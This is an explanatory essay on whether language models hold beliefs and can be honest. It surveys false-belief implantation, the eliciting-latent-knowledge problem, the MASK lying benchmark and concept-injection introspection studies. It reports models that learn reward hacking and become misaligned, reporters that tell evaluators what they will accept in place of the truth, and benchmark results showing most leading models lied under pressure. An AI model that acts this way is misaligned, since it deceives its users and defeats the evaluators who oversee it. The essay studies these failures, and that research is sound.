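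Slocum and colleagues also trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They counted a falsehood as implanted if the probe classified it as true and the corresponding fact as false. By this test, both prompting and finetuning implanted all but the most blatant falsehoods. But the prompted models abandoned their answers when challenged, so the probe's classification isn't enough to show that a model has a lasting belief. The probe may have detected what the model was treating as true in that conversation.

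In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false statements in a smaller model and added 20 topics they had left alone. They then looked for any single direction that separated the false statements from the rest, training each probe on 59 topics and testing it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed three of the five invented events from before the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its original training data ended) and all of those from after it.

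A difference in activations doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the other falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues found that one of these probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, which might have affected the activations. A person may likewise remember a surprising fact differently from a dull one and believe both.

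Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to accept any falsehood placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact between the markers before each document, and tested it on new false facts. They counted a response as showing belief if it relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such responses rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

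They also looked for signs of unstated disbelief using the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a network into the words those activations would favour at the output. When the original model processed text that relied on a false fact from its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in its activations. In the trained model, such words were about as rare for these falsehoods as for true facts. A model finetuned on a single falsehood also showed no sign of disbelieving it, but did show signs of disbelieving others.

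The trained model was still more likely than the finetuned ones to give up its answer when a user pushed back. It also accepts the fact only while the fact is in the prompt, which may be closer to taking someone's word during a conversation than to holding a settled belief. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised the measured rate, but they warn that training a model to pass a test makes the test weaker evidence of belief.

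Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted view affects what a model learns later. Models that learn to reward hack, or get a high score by exploiting a flaw in how their training grades them, can become misaligned in other ways too. Telling a model during this training that reward hacking is acceptable prevents the broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny instead trained models beforehand on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models then spoke favourably of it, but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it.

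The implanted view thus changed what the models said but didn't affect later learning as the researchers wanted. This isn't quite a false belief, since whether reward hacking is acceptable is partly a question of values. Jose and Stastny also found that documents could steer later learning predictably when they introduced a new association, but overriding an existing one was harder. The weakness of the inverse cube law fits this pattern, because the law conflicts with much of the physics the model had already learned.

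*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of tendencies that resemble belief, rather than crisp beliefs. This describes the gravity model well, which relied on the law in one setting and rejected it in another. It fits the cake model less well, because that model's recipes, code and arguments mostly agreed. Chalmers similarly suggests that a model probably has a false belief if it gives the same wrong answer however people ask, but may be making a different judgment each time if its answer changes with the prompt.

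### A model that is wrong about most things

These experiments support the view that a model can believe a particular falsehood, but they don't show that it could be wrong about most things. The model that believed cakes should be baked in hotter ovens still knew what cakes, ovens and bakeries were, as step 5 of Davidson's argument requires. Slocum and colleagues also trained their standard probe on general knowledge that the model had right before using it to detect the model's false beliefs.

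That procedure could fail completely on a model whose errors were general. Researchers could train a model from scratch on texts in which every statement is replaced with its negation, such as "Paris is not in France" and "Penguins can fly". Its activations might separate true statements from false ones perfectly, but with false statements in the role that true ones usually have. A probe trained on the correct labels would then indicate that the model believed only truths, while the model's answers, such as that penguins can fly, would suggest the opposite.

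Davidson could reasonably reply that this model may use "not" to affirm and its absence to deny, in which case its answers are all correct in an odd dialect of English. As with the lesion classifier's two labels, the pattern of answers doesn't rule out such a swap. We can call the model wrong only by appealing to what "not" means in English.

The dialect reply doesn't work if the errors follow no simple rule. Suppose instead that someone invents a false geography, history and biology, and trains a model on a consistent library of books about them. Lewis would attribute to the model the false beliefs we would have formed from the same books. Herrmann and Levinstein's exception for specially written text seems to apply here too. Their usual reason for requiring accuracy is that true beliefs explain success, but this model would predict its books well because it had stored their falsehoods.

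Researchers could test such a model by training a probe on the books' claims instead of on the truth. If the probe worked on new topics, and changing the activations changed the answers as expected, this would be evidence that the model represented those claims as true, even though most of them were false. The test would still rely on the public meanings of words such as "Paris" and "penguin", which come from people who are mostly right about where Paris is and which birds can fly.

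## When two meanings earn the same training feedback

An AI system's answers would be more useful on questions where people can't check them, but people also can't correct its mistakes on those questions during training. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a system to report what it knows about events that its evaluators can't see. A system can earn perfect marks in training either by reporting what it takes to be true or by predicting what its evaluators will accept, and it isn't obvious that its answers mean the same thing in both cases.

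### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes a camera's video so far and a possible plan, and predicts the video that would follow. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and the AI carries out the plan with the best one. Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a convincing fake while its predicted video still looks perfect.

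To predict that video, the predictor must somehow have registered the swap. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple plans, where people can tell from the video what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly about complicated ones.

Training could produce a "direct translator", a reporter that converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. Training could also produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. Both give the right answer about every simple plan, so they have the same loss. When a plan swaps the diamond for a fake, the translator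 answers that the diamond is not in the vault, while the simulator answers that it is.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that other reporters could also answer every training question correctly. It adds that the name "human simulator" wrongly suggests that the reporter wants to imitate people, when it may only have learned to reason as they do.

Better labels rule out only some of the wrong reporters. A person could operate the vault, stage a swap that would fool other people, and then label the video correctly. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could invent. The second reporter would still miss a swap that relied on physics nobody knows. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but then a reporter could simulate the better-informed people.

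### The weather reporter

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to state the problem mathematically. In these diagrams, circles represent facts about the environment, squares represent an agent's decisions, diamonds represent its rewards, and arrows show what affects what. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), researchers can infer some of an agent's possible incentives from the arrows without knowing the exact probabilities.

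The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question Q and three measurements, M₁, M₂ and M₃, for temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its decision D is an answer. Y is whether the sun was shining. Arrows run from Y to the measurements, because sunshine affects them, but no arrow runs from Y to D, because the AI has no direct access to the sunshine. There is also no arrow from Y to the reward U, because the developers have no record of the sunshine and so can't base a reward on it.

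A variable is observable for an agent if the agent has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise, so the same variable can be latent for one agent and observable for another. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, but it was latent for them until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. In ELK, "latent" means latent for whoever is asking the question. The AI may know more than the asker because it has more data, or because it interprets the same data better. For example, a drone's operator might receive all of the drone's laser measurements but be unable to interpret them.

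An agent is robustly capable if it gives the answers that are best for its reward, however the probabilities in its environment change. Suppose the weather AI learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If its reward depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable AI will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

Friedl and colleagues define a truthful answer as one that is true: the answer y to a question about Y is truthful if Y = y. An honest answer is the agent's own best guess. If o is what the agent observes and P_A gives the probabilities in its own model of the world, the answer y is honest if

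P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

So an AI that is 60 per cent confident of sunshine is honest if it answers that the sun was shining, whether or not it was. Similarly, a football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false, and a referee who wrongly thinks that excellent linesmen have taken bribes will make more such calls. Even a direct translator may be wrong in this way. *Is ELK enough?* describes predictors for which a direct translator would answer that the diamond is in the vault, wherever the diamond was.

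### When rewarding true answers favours honest ones

Developers usually can't read an AI's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. But they can often encourage it by rewarding true answers. Suppose a referee earns a bonus for every call that an infallible video review confirms after the match. If he is 90 per cent sure that a player was offside, he expects a 90 per cent chance of the bonus if he says so and a 10 per cent chance if he says the opposite. The honest call is therefore his best choice, even if his belief is false.

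Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent's honest answers are always true if the agent has enough information and is capable enough. It has enough information if its observations always make the true answer more probable than any other. The capability condition relies on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024). They showed that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that adapts almost perfectly to every change must have learned an almost accurate causal model of its environment. As the agent's model becomes more accurate, the probability it assigns to the true answer approaches 1. Once that probability passes one half, the agent's best guess is the true answer. The proof covers only settings in which the agent's answer affects nothing but its reward.

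Evaluators don't have to be perfect for this to work. If they press the wrong button on a random 2 per cent of days, a true answer still earns the reward 98 per cent of the time. Systematic mistakes do more harm. If the evaluators take every warm, dry day for a sunny one, an AI earns more reward by calling those days sunny even when they're cloudy. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess an "evaluation simulator". They prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator.

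### The impossibility theorem

The impossibility theorem concerns evaluators who make no mistakes in training at all. It has four conditions:

- The agent earns its reward by matching the evaluator's best guess.
- That guess is right in every training environment.
- It is wrong in at least one environment outside training.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training environments. This means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

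Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals an agent might have: giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. In every training environment, the same answers achieve both. An agent that has an accurate model of the world and always tries to match the evaluator earns the maximum reward throughout training. It is therefore robustly capable in those environments, and the fourth condition implies that the developers can't rule it out. In an environment where the evaluator is wrong, the agent will give the evaluator's answer even though its own model supports a different one.

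Friedl and colleagues treat this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a capable agent pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. They also describe a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model might learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. Nobody could tell which from its answers until it labelled code with bugs that the engineer would miss.

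### 10,000 correct answers

Suppose the weather AI receives hourly measurements, but its evaluators see only a summary with the day's highest temperature, total rainfall and average wind speed. The question is always whether the sun was shining at noon. The training data cover 10,000 days in a region where the sun shines at noon only on warm, dry days, and on all of them, so the evaluators are right every time.

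The developers train two systems, and both score 10,000 out of 10,000. The honest reporter gives its best guess of the sunshine from the hourly measurements. The simulator works out what the summary will show and answers as the evaluators would.

The developers then try both systems for 500 days in a new region. On 20 of those days, warm air arrives during the night under thick cloud. The evaluators see a warm, dry day and reasonably conclude that it was sunny, since most warm, dry days there are. But the hourly measurements show that the temperature rose in the dark and barely changed during the day. Both systems model the weather well enough to infer that it was cloudy. The honest reporter answers "no", and the simulator answers "yes".

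| | Honest reporter | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' score in training | 10,000 of 10,000 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Evaluators' score in the new region | 480 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Answers in the new region that are true of the weather | 500 of 500 | 480 of 500 |

The evaluators would conclude that the simulator is the better system. If the developers added the new days to the training data, the honest reporter would score 10,480 out of 10,500 and the simulator would still have a perfect score. Further training would then push the honest reporter towards simulating the evaluators.

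More training days from the first region would not have helped. If misleading days had been as common there as in the new region, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 independent days would have been 0.96^10,000, less than 1 in 10^177. A perfect score is therefore excellent evidence that the system will do well on similar days, but since both systems were certain to get it, it is no evidence about which one the developers have.

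A sunshine recorder would help because it would let the evaluators check for sunshine directly, as Galle's telescope let him see Neptune. The simulator would then lose marks on the 20 cloudy days. But a different simulator could predict what evaluators with a recorder would accept, and its answers would match the honest reporter's until the recorder broke.

### About the weather or about the evaluators

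On the 20 cloudy days, the simulator may be saying something false about the weather or something true about what its evaluators would accept.

If the system's answer has its public meaning, "Yes" in reply to "Was the sun shining at noon?" means that the sun was shining at noon, however the developers trained the system. In that case, the simulator has made 20 false statements and the honest reporter has made none.

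The answer is less clear if content depends on what training selected for. Training rewarded answers that matched the evaluators' verdicts, and those verdicts always matched the weather. The 10,000 rewards therefore fit "the sun was shining" and "the evaluators would accept that the sun was shining" equally well, just as a classifier's training fits both "dog" and "dog or fox at dusk" if it includes no foxes at dusk. One could argue that the answers are about the evaluators, because their verdict would have determined the reward even if it had been wrong. But the two systems had identical rewards, so the honest reporter's answers would also be about the evaluators, and the honest reporter would be the one that made 20 mistakes. One could instead argue, as Coelho Mollo and Millière might, that the answers are about the weather, because the evaluators were trying to reward true answers.

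Training history is more useful for interpreting the systems' internal states, which differ. Training kept a state in the honest reporter because it carried information about sunshine, and a state in the simulator because it carried information about the evaluators' verdicts. On a cloudy day, the simulator may correctly represent internally what the evaluators will accept, and use that representation to print a false sentence about the weather.

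If content depends on the function a system serves in deployment, it varies with the user. A solar power company that wants to know about sunshine gets 20 false answers out of 500 from the simulator. A company that trains weather evaluators could use the same system to predict their verdicts, and all 500 answers would then be correct.

We can call the simulator dishonest only if we use the public meaning of its output. A system is honest if what it says agrees with what it believes. If "the sun was shining" in the simulator's output meant that the evaluators would accept this, the simulator would believe what it said on all 500 days, so it would be honest. The solar company's purpose isn't enough to make the simulator dishonest either. If the simulator had printed "The evaluators would say that the sun was shining," its output would have been just as useless to the company, but honest. The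 only relevant difference between that sentence and the one it printed is what the English words mean. Friedl and colleagues assume public meanings when they stipulate that every question refers unambiguously to one variable, in a language that the agent and its developers share.

A dishonest system must also have a belief that conflicts with its answer. The simulator in the proof has one because it has an accurate model of the world. A real system might predict the evaluators' verdict without working out whether it was cloudy, and then its false answer would be more like repeating a rumour than lying. Christiano and colleagues suggest some signs that a system knows its answer is wrong: it understands the question, the answer is clearly false, and it correctly predicts the observable effects of what it denies. If the simulator answers that the sun was shining but predicts that a solar panel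 at the station produced very little power at noon, it has probably registered the cloud.

People and an AI may not share the concepts that a question needs. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI whose model of the world contains viruses instead. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party and someone asks the AI whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the AI should answer "yes" if a virus spread among the guests, but "no" if somebody poisoned them. The AI would then use "miasma" to mean whatever normally causes the pattern of illness that people explain with that word. Friedl and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent's model has the same variables as the true model of its environment. They leave open what would count as an honest answer if a question matched nothing in the agent's model.

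### What the theorem leaves open

Friedl and colleagues claim in their abstract that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback in training. Their theorem is narrower, because it applies only to strategies that are indifferent in their sense. Much of the conclusion follows directly from that condition, because developers who can't rule out any agent that performs perfectly in training can't rule out a simulator that does. Friedl and colleagues also prove that such a simulator always exists under the other three conditions, however many correct answers the evaluator gives.

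The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce a simulator, which might be one in two or one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues wanted a strategy that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any strategy that failed in a single plausible scenario, however unlikely. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that such a strategy is possible at perhaps 50 per cent.

Developers who would accept a good chance of success without a guarantee could rely on what training tends to favour, for instance by penalising complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to match each human concept to something in the predictor. This seems to favour the translator, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the matching becomes more complicated as the predictor's own model grows, while the model of human reasoning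 stays the same size. In the weather example, the simulator's extra work is to reconstruct the summary and predict a verdict, which may add very little complexity to a system that has already learned a lot about people from text.

In 2022, Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, ran a contest for better strategies. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes. Some of the others started from a pair of situations with identical videos, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, whereas the translator's answers differ, so developers might reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's activations. But a dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the activations as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

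Christiano and colleagues concluded that developers probably need to use more than a system's behaviour, since a good reporter and a bad one can behave identically in training. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) tested one way of doing this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then applied truth probes to the models' activations. The probes usually indicated the correct answer even when the model's output was false, especially in the middle layers.

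This is encouraging, but Mallen and colleagues could check their probes against known correct answers. The developers of the weather AI could not do this for the sunshine on the 20 cloudy days. If they trained a probe on the simulator's activations using labels from the 10,000 training days, it might find either the state that tracks sunshine or the state that tracks the evaluators' verdicts, because the two agreed on all those days. To find out which, they would need days when the evaluators were wrong and someone else had recorded the sunshine.

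## Honesty measured apart from accuracy, and a model's reports about itself

A false answer about the weather misleads a solar company whether the system made a mistake or lied, but the two faults have different remedies. More measurements could help if the system mistook a cloudy day for a sunny one, but not if it registered the cloud and answered "sunny" because its evaluators reward that answer. The company can't distinguish the two cases with a test that only counts false answers.

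### Truthful, honest and undeluded

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties that a system can have:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes, and what it believes is true. But a system can also make a true statement when it has a false belief and intends to mislead. For example, a system that believes Paris is in Germany might say that it is in France in order to deceive someone.

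Evans and colleagues recommend that standards for AI require truthfulness rather than honesty. An inspector can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the facts, but checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and a developer could build a system too opaque for anyone to tell. A network of systems may also produce a falsehood even though no system in it said anything it disbelieved, much as a company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat what her colleagues know to be false. And if training rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion.

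No system is always right, so "Truthful AI" proposes penalising only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The paper defines an AI "lie" without mentioning belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth.

This means the inspector doesn't need to know what the system believes, but she still has to know what its statement means. To check honesty, she would need to know both.

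*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities discussed at a conference of more than 100 participants, keeps the notion of belief. It defines dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" to be false, and incompetence as stating something false that the system assesses to be true. If researchers can't tell what, if anything, the system assesses to be true, honesty is "operationally undefined". Some false answers fit neither definition, because the system had no view and guessed.

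### The MASK benchmark

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to measure a model's honesty without reading its beliefs from activations. They ask the model a question when it has no reason to lie, then check whether it contradicts that answer when it has a reason to.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 per cent). Each also has a human-written "pressure prompt", which gives the model a reason to state a falsehood without telling it to lie. Some prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. Others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, supply convenient statistics, write disinformation, or stand by a falsehood it has already told.

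Ren and colleagues ask the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms to find out what it believes. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions. They count consistent answers as a belief and otherwise record "no belief". They skip these questions when the pressure prompt itself supplies the facts.

A second language model then works out how each answer settles the proposition. An answer such as "some people say" settles nothing, so it counts as evasion. Finally, a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the facts to measure accuracy.

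Suppose a model's neutral answers put the poverty rate at 15 per cent. If it also gives 15 per cent under pressure, it is honest but inaccurate. If it instead gives 4 per cent, it is lying. It would also count as lying if it gave the true figure of 11.4 per cent, because the honesty score doesn't use the facts.

Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models, none newer than early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current systems. Most of the leading models lied in more than a third of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated its belief most often, in 47.6 per cent of cases. The table gives the published results for five models, and its last two columns can be calculated from the others.

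| Model | Accuracy | Stated its belief | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Lies as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |

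In a stricter version of the test, the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if the model lied even once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose to 42.1 per cent and GPT-4o's to 63.0 per cent.

Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. But the honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, so a model gets full credit for evading a question or having no belief. Llama 3.2 1B had the best honesty score, although it stated a belief in fewer than one case in seven. When Ren and colleagues removed the cases without a belief, the negative correlation became weaker, and in the ten-run version it disappeared. The results are therefore good evidence that size didn't make these models more honest, but weaker evidence that it made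 them less honest.

Some of the falsehoods were not due to ignorance. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, Llama 2 7B's honesty score rose by about 12 points. The instruction contained no facts, so it can't have corrected any mistaken beliefs.

### If the two answers differ in content

MASK treats every answer as ordinary English, so its distinction between honesty and accuracy depends on an assumption about what the model's words mean, both in the neutral setting and under pressure.

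The same words could sometimes differ in content because a term has more than one definition. Poverty, for example, can be defined in several ways, and a model under pressure might choose the definition that gives the lowest rate. That figure would conflict with the one it gave without pressure and might well mislead a reader, but the model would not have contradicted what it believes. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by using simple propositions about verifiable facts.

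More radically, the setting might change what all of the model's statements mean. Suppose "the rate was 11.4 per cent" in a neutral answer means that this is the accepted figure, while "the rate was 4 per cent" in a press release means that this is what a press officer would write. Both could be true, and the model could believe both, so MASK would record lies where there were none. It could also miss a change of content if a model printed the same sentence in both settings but meant something different each time.

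More questions in English won't rule this out, because someone can reinterpret each new answer in the same way. Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement was true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of the cases where it had clearly been honest or dishonest. This is useful evidence that the verdicts aren't just errors by the judging model, but "no, that was false" is another English sentence, and MASK depends on it having its usual meaning.

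The best defence of MASK is that English words have public meanings. People who read the press release will take it to be about poverty, and the model's training on press releases doesn't change that. Similarly, the bank couldn't give "high risk" a special meaning without telling Lucie. If the words have their public meanings, the model's statement under pressure contradicts its neutral one, whatever is happening inside the model.

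The contradiction isn't necessarily a lie. An actor who says he is the Prince of Denmark uses words with their usual meaning, but he isn't trying to make anyone believe them. Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that conflicts with one's belief, intending someone to accept it. Their scoring tests only for the conflict. They rely on the scenarios to supply the intention, so they exclude obvious fiction and silly examples.

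The neutral answers show only what the model believes in the neutral setting, and a pressure prompt might change that belief. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt can make a truth probe classify a falsehood as something the model accepts. A model in that state would be deluded rather than dishonest. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that claim to offer new evidence, but a belief might shift anyway. Researchers could check by running a truth probe while the model answers under pressure, but they would have to train the probe on statements whose truth they know, so the measure of honesty would no longer be fully separate from accuracy.

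### A thought about bread

There is no reference for checking a model's statements about its own states, as there is for the poverty rate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, Lindsey (2025) therefore created the states himself. He told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on some trials. He then asked whether they detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

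To make a thought about bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. What remains is a vector v for bread. During a trial, he added it to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength of the injection. For a response to count as a success, the model had to report the injection before it mentioned the concept. Otherwise it might have noticed that it kept writing about bread and worked out the rest.

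Lindsey used vectors for 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials when the vector was injected about two thirds of the way through the network at a suitable strength. The production models reported no injected concepts in 100 trials without an injection, but a true false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would still produce that result more than a third of the time. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The models didn't answer "yes" any more often, so the injections weren't simply making them agreeable.

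Lindsey's experiment depends on a decision about what the vector represents. He based that decision on the English word in the request that produced the vector, and on the fact that injecting the vector strongly makes a model talk about that word. This combines information with use, as Harding and Yetman recommend. Because he didn't rely on the model's report to decide what the vector represents, the report can be false, as it would be if he injected the vector for bread and the model reported a thought about apples.

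Lindsey acknowledges that the vectors may carry other meanings for the model. He recorded the bread vector when the model was about to talk about bread, so it might be closer to an intention to discuss bread than to a thought about it. He also injected the negatives of his vectors. The models detected these about as often as the originals, and named things such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the models made these answers up, but nobody knows what the negative of the bread vector represents, so we can't tell whether "mirror" was wrong.

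A report can depend on an internal state and still be false. In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the vector for that word earlier in the conversation, the model more often claimed that the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. That claim was false in the ordinary sense of "meant to say", because Lindsey had chosen the word.

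### Replications

Other researchers have since found similar effects in open-weight models. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into a Qwen model while it processed the first turn of a conversation, removed it, and asked about it in the second turn. The model almost never reported the injection until they added a document explaining how it might detect one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest public models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B and other models.

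| Experiment | Model | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, counting only correctly named concepts | 0 of 100 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% at the best layer | 0 of 30 |
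| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% at the best layer | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the experiments used different layers, strengths and ways of scoring. But they show that the ability isn't unique to Claude, and that it depends heavily on the prompt and training. The document that helped Qwen made a Llama model less accurate. Before posttraining, Gemma reported an injection on about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one, so its reports were uninformative. Macar and colleagues traced the ability to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

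### What the reports are about

Detecting an injected thought and naming it seem to be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen3-235B. When the model reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75 per cent of the time, and these wrong guesses had no evident connection to the injected concepts. It also answered "apple" with 97 per cent probability when simply asked to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. A correct answer of "bread" may show only that a model with a bread vector in its activations tends to say "bread". Macar and colleagues likewise found that detecting and naming use largely different mechanisms.

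Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They injected one of nine concepts and looked at which one the model's activations favoured when it had to choose from a list. With the most helpful prompt, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. It identified "programming" almost every time, but never "bread" or "cats". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this method doesn't clearly distinguish recognising a concept from being more inclined to mention it.

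It is also unclear whether the models detect injections specifically or only notice that their state is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials with no injection but an odd prompt, such as one telling the model that it is obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often classified these as injections. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options, they failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

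This is the disjunction problem again. The models were wrong about the odd prompts if "I detect an injected thought" has its ordinary English meaning, but right if it means that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models can introspect. They accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where those states came from, and that training could probably teach a model to tell the sources apart.

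Such training might also help settle what the reports are about. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) benchmarks its method against a model that had learned to detect injections. That model accurately detected injections of new concepts and raised no false alarms on unaltered runs. On a theory like Millikan's, training that rewards correct reports of injections could give the state behind those reports the function of indicating injections. But the training would have to include odd prompts and penalise the model for falsely reporting injections in response to them. Otherwise, the state's function could equally well be to indicate that something is unusual.

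Singh and colleagues also require that a model represent its activations as its own states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size might detect injections very reliably without meeting this requirement. The printed sentence would be about activations because of what the English words mean, even if the internal state that triggered it didn't represent activations at all.

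The same distinction matters when a model denies detecting an injection. On trials where their models answered "no", Lederman and Mahowald found that the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as much as they did without an injection. By the Singapore definition, a false denial is dishonest only if the model assesses it to be false, and a leaning towards "yes" in the middle layers may not amount to an assessment that there was an injection.

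### "I am in pain"

In some of Lindsey's trials, Claude also claimed to have an emotional reaction to the injection. He didn't test these claims, and his procedure can't easily be extended to them. A researcher could make a vector from the request "Tell me about pain", inject it, and check whether the model reports a thought about pain. But the model could have that thought without being in pain, as a doctor does when reading a textbook. If the model answered "I am in pain", the researcher would have nothing to compare the answer with, because nobody has identified a state in a language model that is known to be pain.

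Models' claims about experience also change for reasons that have little to do with experience. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B whether a researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. When they injected an unrelated concept, the model said yes in 29 per cent of its coherent answers at one setting. Denials are no more reliable. Macar and colleagues suspected that posttraining teaches models to deny having thoughts, and when they trained models to affirm having thoughts instead, the models detected many more injections. A model that consistently denies being in pain would count as honest by MASK's method, even if its developers had trained it to give that answer.

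None of this settles what the sentence means. If a model's words have their public meanings, as Mandelkern and Linzen argue for names, then "pain" means pain, and the sentence is false unless something is in pain. It is less obvious what that something would be, because "I" might refer to the network, to this one conversation, or to the assistant character that the network has learned to play. Lindsey leaves open how far models connect internal states with that character in particular.

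On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the sentence has only the meaning a reader gives it, so the model has neither told the truth nor lied about its feelings.

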